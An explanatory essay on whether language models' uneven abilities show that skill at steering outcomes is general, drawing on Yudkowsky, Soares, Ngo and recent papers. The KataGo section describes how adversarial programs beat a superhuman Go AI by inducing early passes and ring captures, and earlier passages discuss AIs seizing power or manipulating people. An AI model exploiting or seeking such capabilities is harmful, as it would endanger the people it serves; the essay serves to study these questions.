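# Uneven abilities of language models as evidence on whether skill at steering outcomes is general

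## The claim of a general steering skill and the uneven abilities that challenge it

A large language model is a neural network trained first to continue text and then to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with tools. Its abilities are uneven in ways that surprise users. For example, a model that is very good at hard mathematics may be poor at running a vending machine.

This unevenness bears on a long-standing argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. One step of the argument is that skill at bringing about outcomes is largely a single ability, so a system that has it in one domain is close to having it in all of them. A mixed record of successes and failures looks like evidence against that step, though whether it is depends on the exact claim, which its defenders have stated more carefully than this one-sentence summary does.

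### Prediction and steering

The vocabulary of prediction and steering comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define intelligence by the work it does. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both count as engines because they turn another kind of energy into motion. Likewise, they count anything that predicts and steers as intelligent. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe. Steering is choosing actions so that the world ends up in one set of states rather than another, and it includes planning, design and getting around obstacles.

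Their example of a steerer is Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish finds moves that lead to checkmate whatever the opponent tries, and it does this better than any person, but it can steer only chess games. Chess is one *domain*, a family of tasks that share subject matter and actions. Software and running a shop are other domains.

*Steering skill* is how well a system steers toward an outcome, regardless of which outcome it is. *Steering systems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this distinction with the chess program Stockfish, which aims to win at both level 1 and level 9 but is much better at winning at level 9.

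A thermostat keeps a room near one temperature through a fair range of conditions, but it lacks most of the skill of steering. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *The Road to Wanting*, it doesn't predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from how events turned out. Reliable steering also involves anticipating obstacles, adapting when circumstances change and staying on target, as they describe it in *Resources for Chapter 3*. Described this abstractly, these abilities seem to belong to no particular domain, which is much of the appeal of treating steering as one skill. But the abstract description doesn't show that the abilities are general, since Stockfish also searches and looks ahead, and does so only in chess.

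Good predictors who start from the same information converge, since their predictions are checked against the same reality. Good steerers may still pursue different outcomes, as two equally able generals on opposing sides do. Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, a rule for trading outcomes off against one another. Beliefs can be checked against observation, but observation doesn't determine which utility function an agent should have.

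In a footnote they qualify this. The destination may be free, but some steering strategies are perhaps good for any destination, just as an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where the pupil wants to go. That is plausible, but the claim of a general skill requires more. Driving lessons help a driver reach any destination, but they do little for someone who has to run a shop. A skill can be useful for many goals and still be limited to one domain. For example, a chess program could use much the same search to look for ways to lose, but it would still only play chess.

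Prediction and steering are also hard to separate inside a machine. Predicting the physical world well requires theories, which require experiments, and an experimenter who discovers halfway through that the magnets are too weak has to change plans. Yudkowsky and Soares count even choosing what to think about next as steering. So a system whose training rewards only prediction may also learn some steering. It is unclear from the definitions alone how much it would learn or how well that skill would transfer to other tasks.

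### Degrees of generality

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* that generality comes in degrees, rather than being something a system either has or lacks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play checkers. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built for the board game Go, used learning algorithms that applied more widely. A variant of them broke records at chess and also excelled at Atari video games. These programs still could not fetch milk from the store, but they were more general than Deep Blue.

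Only the learning method was general. It worked for both Go and chess, but each game needed its own training run, and a network trained on Go could play only Go. With language models, the question is mostly whether the trained network itself is general, meaning that the same set of learned abilities serves many domains.

In a second illustration, Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises turn-by-turn directions to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, since Beth has to spend time planning hers. But Alice will struggle when they both have to go somewhere new without directions. Beth can also find a way round rush-hour traffic, or even design the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that one should assess a system's generality by how much it learns, not how much it knows.

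A test on familiar routes cannot distinguish Alice from Beth, and may even favour Alice. Much of the evidence about language models has the same problem, because it is hard to know which tasks are unfamiliar to a system that has read a large part of the internet.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "more general" loosely to mean able to predict and steer in a wider range of environments. They admit that they know of no way to count environments and challenges that would make this a formal definition. Without such a measure, a system's *ability profile*, the list of its scores across a set of abilities or tasks, does not by itself show how general the system is.

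*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes a stronger claim, that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks, and that any genius engineer would also be a genius schemer. The piece carries a disclaimer that it does not represent Yudkowsky's or Soares's views. On this view of intelligence, the odd failures of present models may show only that those models do not yet have general intelligence, and would be little evidence about what happens when one does.

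The essay *General intelligence* warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that there is only a long list of separate abilities because no mind is good at everything. A small program can solve certain mathematical problems that a far larger mind cannot, but it is still remarkable that humans learn so many more domains than chimpanzees do. A single silly failure is therefore poor evidence against a central ability. The distribution of failures could be evidence, but interpreting it requires knowing what the models have had practice at.

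### The two stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next.

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the truth, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain why with a forecast about the sky. Suppose it will be blue with probability 0.8 and grey with probability 0.2. If the score were simply the probability given to the truth, an honest forecaster would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A forecaster who always announced blue with complete certainty would average 0.8, so training would reward false confidence. (Yudkowsky and Soares put the honest average at 0.64, which omits the second term; the comparison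 comes out the same way.) With logarithms, a forecaster who gives blue a probability *q* averages

0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*),

and this is highest at exactly *q* = 0.8. Logarithms also add. The score for predicting the sky and the wetness of the ground is the same whether one treats them as one question or as two.

This rule applies to recipes, court judgments and proofs, so pretraining trains the model on every domain that has text, though some domains have far more text than others. Pretraining does not directly reward the model for getting things done.

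The second stage, reinforcement learning, trains steering directly, mostly on tasks where results are easy to check. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring ones more likely. Human raters supply some of the scores. In mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, which allows a great many trials without a person scoring each one. This is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Models trained this way have learned to break a problem into intermediate steps and to backtrack when an approach fails.

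### Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued over Discord about whether skill at steering outcomes is general, with Soares moderating. The language model available to them was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before and had only pretrained. Yudkowsky prefaced the transcript with a request that nobody summarise any one reply as his main argument, since each reply answered a particular question.

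Ngo suggested that AIs might understand the world much better than people do while being much less *agentic*, a term Ngo used to mean roughly having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that people tend to propose an AI that does one thing and not another because they do not see what the two have in common. Yudkowsky added that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can design cars anyway. Yudkowsky had used this example years earlier against the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that an AI would need training in many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. GPT-3 was simpler in design and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued for at the time.

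The example people remember from the exchange also involves cars. Yudkowsky said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because the two problems share too much. Training a system to drive red cars also makes it able to drive blue ones, whether or not the developer wants that. The developer might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to.

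The dispute is over whether proving theorems and manipulating people take mostly the same skill, like driving a red car and driving a blue one, or different skills, like driving and swimming. Yudkowsky thought they were closer than they look because a difficult problem contains many subproblems, and an easy way to solve them all is to use patterns that overlap and fit together. What makes these patterns fit together also makes them carry over to other problems. Many kinds of search, including the gradual adjustment of a neural network, would find such patterns before finding a separate solution for each subproblem. His precedent was human evolution, in which natural selection favored chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other people, but never nuclear engineering, and still produced a species that builds reactors.

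Ngo thought the precedent depended on a peculiarity of biology. A genome is too small to carry what the parents knew, so every human has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours brains that are good at learning new things. AI training has no such bottleneck. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck was one reason humans generalise, but not that AIs would stay narrow without it.

Ngo and Yudkowsky also read GPT-3 differently. Ngo took it as some evidence against a close tie between reasoning and pursuing outcomes, since it could do a number of reasoning tasks without being very agentic, but he still counted it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. He added that the outlook would have been worse if reasoning had appeared only after training in complex reinforcement-learning environments. (Models are now trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning, so they are not as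 clean a case as GPT-3 was.) Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was very unlike what natural selection had built and ran on "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", which makes it like Alice in the later parable, but with a very large number of routes.

They more or less agreed that one can recognise shallowness by giving the system an example slightly outside its training data and watching it fail. Yudkowsky then mentioned a case that had gone the other way. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown that the ability to work out 27 × 18 is close to the ability to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, though one might have guessed that a model could learn the first without the second.

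To illustrate a missing skill, Ngo described a hypothetical agent trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It reasons powerfully over that span, but when it has to run for a month it forgets what it is doing, because its training never required long-term memory. One could say that the agent steers well but lacks memory, or that steering well includes holding on to a purpose for a month. Much of the later evidence is ambiguous in the same way.

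Both men also thought that ignorance distorts judgment here, but they worried about opposite errors. Yudkowsky complained that people who do not know what theorem-proving draws on will imagine it as more separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo countered that people who do not know the mechanisms behind human abilities will lump those abilities together. Yudkowsky also accepted this point, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

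Later that month Ngo made a positive case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Systems far less general than people had thought necessary had succeeded at chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding. Ngo expected the same to happen with programming, many white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. To memorise more patterns, a system has to grasp them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and when the patterns come from the real world, it gradually forms a model of the world. Ngo also doubted that humans owe their success to a new core algorithm, because chimpanzee brains are so similar to ours and the lineages split so recently. Culture and a few small adaptations seemed a better explanation. Yudkowsky allowed that one could believe in the spectrum and still doubt that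 designs like GPT-3's would get far enough along it.

In practice, the question is whether developers can confine a capable system to one domain. Yudkowsky considered an AI that designs molecular machinery but is not superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He thought such a system might be possible, but that it would not arise by default, and he did not know how to build it. If he is right, training a system only on chemistry offers little protection, and safety has to come from the system's goals. If Ngo is right, there may be a long and useful period in which AIs do excellent research, including research on making AI safe, without being much good at seizing power. Both men thought a pure theorem prover might stay narrow for longer than most systems.

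Whether steering skill is general also affects how to interpret a low score. Suppose a model does badly on a test of long-running projects. That is reassuring only until someone trains the model on such projects, if skills are separate, or adds a missing accessory, if the skill is general and the model lacks only that. *Steering systems* emphasizes the second possibility. It argues that most of the effort goes into training the underlying model, while a few lines of code connecting it to tools can supply most of the agency, and that a better component could suddenly make the whole system much better at steering.

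### Jaggedness and shallowness

*Jaggedness* is the common word for unevenness in a model's abilities across tasks, judged against how people do on the same tasks. The term comes from research on office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports a field experiment on how AI affects the productivity and quality of knowledge workers. It came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Co-author Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School recalls in *The Shape of AI* that they wanted a term for how AI does some work incredibly well and other work incredibly badly, in a pattern that has little to do with what people find difficult. A model may be superhuman at working out which disease fits a set of symptoms but bad at fairly simple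 visual puzzles, or good at very hard mathematics but bad at running a vending machine.

Mollick says one large source of this unevenness is that language models do not permanently remember what they learn from a new task. This makes it harder to call current models general, because Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion for generality is learning.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, explains the unevenness by how the models are trained. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he writes that evolution optimised human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while developers optimise language models for imitating text, collecting rewards on mathematics puzzles and winning people's approval. There is no reason for such different pressures to produce the same profile of strengths. Karpathy describes the industry as summoning ghosts rather than growing animals, and he expects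 abilities to spike near the domains where a program can check the answers.

One might expect believers in a general skill to play all this down. Yudkowsky and Soares do the reverse. In *The Shallowness of Current AIs* they present their own list of failures, as of mid-to-late 2025:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, got stuck in repetitive loops in a simple Pokémon video game.
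- KataGo, one of the best Go players in the world, lost in November 2022 to a predictable series of moves that would not have fooled an amateur, and two years later engineers still could not make it robust against such attacks.
- Models that take images as well as text struggled with clock faces and calendars that most ten-year-olds can read.
- Language models flubbed altered versions of a well-known riddle about a doctor, giving the trick answer to the usual version when the altered one had a straightforward answer.

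They compare these with the gold medals that AIs can win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They add that the field is progressing and that it is unclear how long the shallowness will last.

People agree that abilities are uneven but dispute what this means. A single label won't settle the dispute, because the listed failures differ in kind. Reading a clock is largely a matter of vision. The failure on the riddle looks like habit, as when Alice turns left on Third Street. The Pokémon loops come closest to a failure of steering, although the game also requires vision and memory. KataGo is not a language model, and its lapse occurred within the one domain where it is superhuman. Even a skill confined to one domain can have gaps, and such gaps are weak evidence about whether skills carry over between domains.

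### Three views of the unevenness

On the *shared-core view*, one steering skill serves all domains, and uneven results come from uneven *supporting abilities*, meaning whatever else a task needs, such as vision, memory, domain knowledge and working controls. A model that runs a shop badly would, on this view, run it well if it could see the shelves and remember last week's orders.

On the *separate-skills view*, a model has many steering skills, each limited to one domain and learned from training data for that domain. Better eyesight and memory would help the shopkeeper somewhat, but it would stay bad at running a shop until it had practised on shops or something very like them. Hanson's expectations for AI are the closest to this view in the older debate.

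On the *partial-core view*, some steering skill is shared across domains, but it weakens with distance from what the model was trained on. Training on one domain would then improve performance in others (an effect called *transfer*), a good deal in neighbouring domains but only slightly in remote ones. Ngo's spectrum between memorised patterns and general intelligence fits this view.

Yudkowsky is hard to place in this debate. His example of the red and blue cars suggests a shared core, but his description of GPT-3 as a mass of shallow patterns is closer to the separate-skills view. He expected the general skill to appear in systems that had been trained much harder. In a later conversation with Ngo, he granted that GPT-3 had a real advantage in breadth, but said this breadth did not add up to much because the model lacked the depth of even a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence.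 One can therefore consistently hold that current models are patchworks of shallow patterns and that later models will not be.

That combination is coherent, but it means conceding that any demanding job a patchwork can do does not require the core. Soares suggested in the same conversation that the crux might be how useful the shallow systems would become before dangerous ones arrived. Language models have taken on far more demanding jobs since GPT-3.

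## What an uneven profile can and cannot show in theory

A model's success at a task depends on its steering and on its supporting abilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, group those into knowledge of the subject and access to the task, which covers perception and controls, and suppose that all three factors multiply:

success = steering × knowledge × access

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. Multiplication treats each factor as a separate hurdle, so a model that cannot see the screen fails however well it plans. Real tasks are messier (a good planner can sometimes work around poor eyesight), but the formula is enough to show why an ability profile cannot decide between the views on its own.

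A hypothetical one-core model uses the same steering skill, 0.9, for every task. On a text task, its knowledge and access are both 0.95, so it succeeds 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81% of the time. On a visual task, its knowledge is the same, but it can barely make out the screen, so its access is 0.2 and it succeeds 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 17% of the time.

A hypothetical two-skill model sees the screen well. Its knowledge and access are each 0.95 on both tasks, but it steers text tasks with a skill of 0.9 and visual tasks with an unrelated skill of 0.19. It also scores 81% on text tasks and 17% on visual tasks.

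Testing more tasks does not help show whether skill at steering outcomes is general. Any list of scores is consistent with a single core skill at least as high as the best score, because gaps in knowledge and access can explain every lower score. The same list is also consistent with separate skills and perfect knowledge and access, since each skill can equal the score on its task.

An experiment can distinguish the two models. If each is given a plain text description of the screen, so that access to the visual task is 0.95, the one-core model rises to 81%, while the two-skill model stays at 17%. The description must leave all the planning to the model, because listing the promising moves would improve the two-skill model as well.

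### Likelihood ratios and predictions

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of a result on the shared-core view divided by its probability on the separate-skills view. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior odds on the shared-core view. The original profile is equally probable under both models, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. After the repair, each success on the visual task has a ratio of 0.81/0.17, or about 4.7, and each failure 0.19/0.83, or about 0.23. Eight successes in ten attempts would multiply the odds by about 13,000.

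Real profiles can provide some evidence, because people know something about the models' knowledge and access. Failures that cluster on tasks where a model demonstrably sees badly or forgets favour a shared core, while failures on tasks that it perceives and understands well but has never practised favour separate skills. These cases are often hard to tell apart. Developers have trained language models on far more text than, say, video of people running a shop, so a task that is hard for a model to see is often also one that it has barely practised.

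The views come apart more clearly on other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Shared core | Separate skills | Partial core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of a supporting ability | Weak domains rise to about the level of strong ones | Weak domains improve little without practice in them | Domains close to the training data rise most |
| Transfer from training in one domain | Steering improves everywhere that supporting abilities allow | Gains stay in the domain | Gains shrink with distance |
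| Mechanisms inside the network | The same planning machinery serves unrelated domains, and damage to it harms them all | Damage to one domain's machinery spares the others | Machinery overlaps most between similar domains |
| Trend across model generations | Gaps close as developers fix supporting abilities, sometimes abruptly | Gaps close only where developers add training data | Nearby gaps close and remote ones last |

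The trend is probably the least informative of these, because developers fix supporting abilities and add training data at the same time. The partial-core view is the hardest to test, because its defenders can make it fit almost any result if they wait until they have seen the data to choose how quickly the skill fades. Testing it therefore requires choosing a measure of distance between domains in advance.

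High scores are ambiguous too. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) points out that one cannot deduce how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. Roitblat discusses the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one red square and one black one, while both missing corners are red, so no covering is possible. Both methods give the right answer, but the colouring argument also settles larger boards at once. Success on one board therefore reveals little about the method, though quick success on many boards of different sizes would make it much more likely that the solver used the colouring argument.

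Breadth of performance doesn't require a common ability either. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They distinguish this from the assumption that one hidden ability produces all the scores. A model with enough separate narrow skills would count as general in their sense. They also warn that averages can mislead, since one model may fail only trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only the hardest. They conclude that evaluators don't need to assume a hidden ability. This is reasonable advice for choosing a model to summarise documents, but the argument about catastrophic risk concerns what a model could do in untested domains, where it matters a great deal whether a common ability produces the scores.

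### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to interpret failures with more than one possible cause, so they distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics in 1965. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has misspoken but still knows the past tense of "swim".

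Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should allow for the possibility that a machine, like a person, knows more than its performance shows. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but their poor control of their hands is hiding what they know. When psychologists show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface.

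*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines a language model's performance as how closely its behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and its competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition depends on whether a machine "knows" anything. The paper describes several ways in which a competent model can still perform badly.

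A test sometimes requires a skill it is not meant to measure. To test a model's sensitivity to grammar, researchers can ask it which of two sentences is better English, or they can check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results because the model does not also have to state a judgment about grammar.

A model may also have too little computation for a task. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can refine its internal state for a variable number of steps before it answers. In one test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but has to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to fill in what was too big. After a few steps it favoured "jars", but with more steps it changed to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

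Processes inside a network can also interfere with each other. Small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) can learn a general method while answers they memorised earlier in training still cause errors.

In the formula above, steering is the competence of interest, while knowledge and access are among the things that can hide it. This seems to help the shared-core view, but it can be hard to decide what belongs to the competence. For example, Webb and colleagues found that language models match or surpass the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which the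 models did badly unless they could run code.

Millière and Rathkopf propose a causal test for whether one ability, such as counting, is part of another, such as reasoning by analogy, or only an accessory to it. The test is to find out which parts of the system produce its successes, and see whether a given failure arose in those parts or elsewhere. This rules out some excuses for poor steering. For example, Ngo describes a hypothetical agent that forgets what it is doing during a month-long experiment. If keeping track of its purpose is part of how the agent succeeds at experiments lasting a few hours, then losing track is a failure of steering, not just of memory.

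*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors in comparing models with humans. One is to read human tendencies into a model too readily, and the other is to dismiss a capacity because the model does not exercise it in a recognisably human way. Millière and Rathkopf call a version of the second error "mechanistic chauvinism". A network that has learned a general method of addition can add even if the method is unfamiliar, though one that relies on a giant table of memorised sums cannot. Likewise, a model could plan well without planning as people do.

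*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to excuse human mistakes as performance errors while counting a model's mistakes against its competence. Test conditions may also be unequal. In one comparison on sentences with nested clauses, the people received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Jaggedness is defined by comparison with people, so unequal tests like this one exaggerate it.

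### Whether anything could refute a shared core

One objection to these allowances is that they seem to make the shared-core view impossible to refute. When a model fails, believers in a shared core can always blame something else, such as the model's vision, its memory or the wording of the prompt.

This complaint is fair when nobody tests the excuse, but an excuse can be tested. If poor vision caused the failure, better vision should remove it. Firestone recounts a case in which such a prediction failed. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, which could be because of the shape of their vocal tracts. So researchers placed a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language, which needs only hands. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. This made it much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees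 lack the competence for language.

If a model still fails after a repair, the weight of that failure as evidence depends on how likely the repair is to have worked. Suppose the model in the worked example succeeds in only two of ten attempts after getting the text description. If the description certainly restored access, this result is about 6,400 times more probable on the separate-skills view. If there was only an even chance that it did, the result is only twice as probable on that view, because a model with a shared core would also fail if it still could not make out the screen. Doubt about the repair barely weakens the evidence from a success. Eight successes in ten would still favour the shared core by about 6,500 to 1.

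People who doubt every repair lose little when one fails and gain a lot when one works. For a fair test, experimenters should check the model's access separately, for example by having it report what is on the screen, before anyone sees its task results.

Defenders of the separate-skills view can also explain away contrary evidence. When a model does well in a domain where it seemed to have had no practice, they can always suppose that the training data contained something similar, and outsiders can rarely check this. Defenders of either view should have to say in advance which explanations of this kind they will accept.

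### KataGo's blind spots

Some systems that clearly steer outcomes still fail in odd ways. KataGo, the Go program that lost to a trick no amateur would have fallen for, looks ahead explicitly. One part of its neural network proposes moves, another estimates the chance of winning from a position, and a search procedure uses both to explore a tree of possible continuations. The number of "visits" is roughly how many positions it examines before each move.

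Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their first version played against KataGo without search and got it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They then blocked that method and trained a second attacker with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Amateurs can beat the attacker, so it does not win by playing good Go.

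KataGo misjudges these positions. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. More search helped somewhat, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour a move on a powerful home computer. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

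In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include such positions in its training games, and the attack almost stopped working. After Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports another ring attack, which won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. The extra training had made the attacks harder but had not removed the weakness.

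KataGo steers games of Go very well, yet its ability is uneven even within Go, so a silly mistake by a language model does not show that the model cannot steer. It is debatable whether KataGo's fault lies in steering or in knowledge. Misjudging a position looks like a gap in its knowledge of Go, but KataGo also wins ordinary games partly by judging positions, so by Millière and Rathkopf's causal test, the fault lies in the competence itself.

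The case also shows how much a profile depends on who chose the tests. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring trick, and in a test based on ordinary games it would have looked almost flawless. The famous failures of language models were largely found by people looking for them, so a list of those failures will make a model look more uneven than a random sample of tasks would.

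### The world-model theorem

Failures are weak evidence about what a system has learned, but success across a very wide range of goals can be strong evidence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that succeeds this widely must have learned a model of its environment.

The assumed environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always has at least two actions available. Each action has a fixed probability of leading from one given state to another, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and does not act at random. A goal may be a state to reach, a sequence of states and actions, or a choice between sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth *n* if, on every goal of that depth or less, its chance of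 success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. By giving the agent various goals and watching what it does, an observer can calculate an estimate *p̂* that satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For example, suppose *p* is 0.5 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If this holds for goals up to depth 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value. If it holds up to depth 1,001, the estimate is within 0.024.

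The proof amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a button opens a door with unknown probability *p*. The agent has to press it ten times and must bet that the door will open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first action reveals which bet it chose. A good agent bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is small and switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches the median number of openings. If *p* is 0.3, then "more than 2" wins 62% of the time and "at most 3" wins 65% of the time, so the agent switches at *r* = 3, and the observer can infer that *p* is about 0.3. A less reliable agent may switch somewhat early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

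An observer can repeat this for every action in every state, so the agent's choices contain a complete model of how the environment works. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the model is there, and that the agent might not use it for planning.

An accurate model of an environment is enough, in principle, to work out how to reach any goal in it, which is a good reason to expect skill to carry over from one goal to another. But the theorem covers many goals in a single environment. A program that could reach any chess position on request would need an excellent model of chess, but might have no model of a shop. If the whole world counts as a single environment, the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at practically everything, and no current model is.

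The theorem also gives no information about narrow agents. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent pursuing only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. To open a door right now, an agent only needs to know which button works best, not how often it works. If an agent completely fails even one of the goals in question, its failure rate δ is 1 and the bound is useless.

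In practice the method tolerates some unevenness, so an agent can have an uneven record and still have a good model of the world. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, but when an agent did well on average at deep goals, the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theorem to uneven agents that choose each action from the present state and the goal alone. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any given fraction of the best possible success rate, it falls below that fraction on some sufficiently deep goal. This is because small losses compound. An agent that keeps 99% of the best possible chance at each of 70 stages keeps less than half of it overall. The paper also gives a guarantee for individual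 transitions. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its model of that transition must be accurate, however badly it does elsewhere. This makes precise how an agent's knowledge can be patchy, but it leaves open whether one steering skill or many draw on that knowledge.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. Cifuentes also noticed that an agent that sees only part of the state can pursue the proof's goals by choosing its bet and then wandering at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually reach every state it needs. It only has to work out which bet has the better odds. Passing such tests would demonstrate knowledge of the environment's probabilities, but very little skill at navigating it.

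### Whether generality is all-or-nothing

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis treats general intelligence as a threshold rather than a matter of degree. Ruthenis holds that a universally capable system needs a way to construct whatever mathematical objects would describe a new environment, and also an algorithm that can use any such object. A system with only the first might form an accurate picture of an unfamiliar field but be unable to plan with it.

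Ruthenis argues that the threshold is sharp because it inherits the sharpness of *Turing-completeness*, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A machine either has this ability or does not. If Ruthenis is right, capabilities should jump sharply, as *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* predicts.

Some everyday observations fit the idea of a threshold. People can usually work out why an animal behaves as it does, even when the animal is better at the task, and they keep finding ways to model parts of nature that once baffled them. If human intelligence were a bundle of special skills, one might expect people to understand less of the world than they do.

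The comparison with Turing-completeness can also count against a dramatic jump. Even a very simple system, such as a computer with only one type of instruction, can be Turing-complete. If general intelligence is like that, today's models may already be past the threshold, and the differences that matter would be of degree.

A threshold can also arise from a smooth trend. The sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + … equals 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when *r* is 0.8 and 10 when *r* is 0.9, and it grows without limit as *r* approaches 1. If *r* measured how much each discovery helps a system make the next one, a steady rise in *r* would end in an explosion of discoveries. But the total would be rising quickly before *r* reached 1, so observers would have some warning.

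Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that even people lack general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, and Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that brains are general in Turing's sense, meaning that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

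This is a good argument against expecting any mind to have an even profile, but it is less persuasive against a shared core. Carlsen may lose because a brain can examine only a few positions a second, which is a limit on a supporting ability, like poor access in the worked example. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, most of which have no structure to learn. Real domains share a good deal, including the laws of physics and the people in them, so a single skill could still serve many of them.

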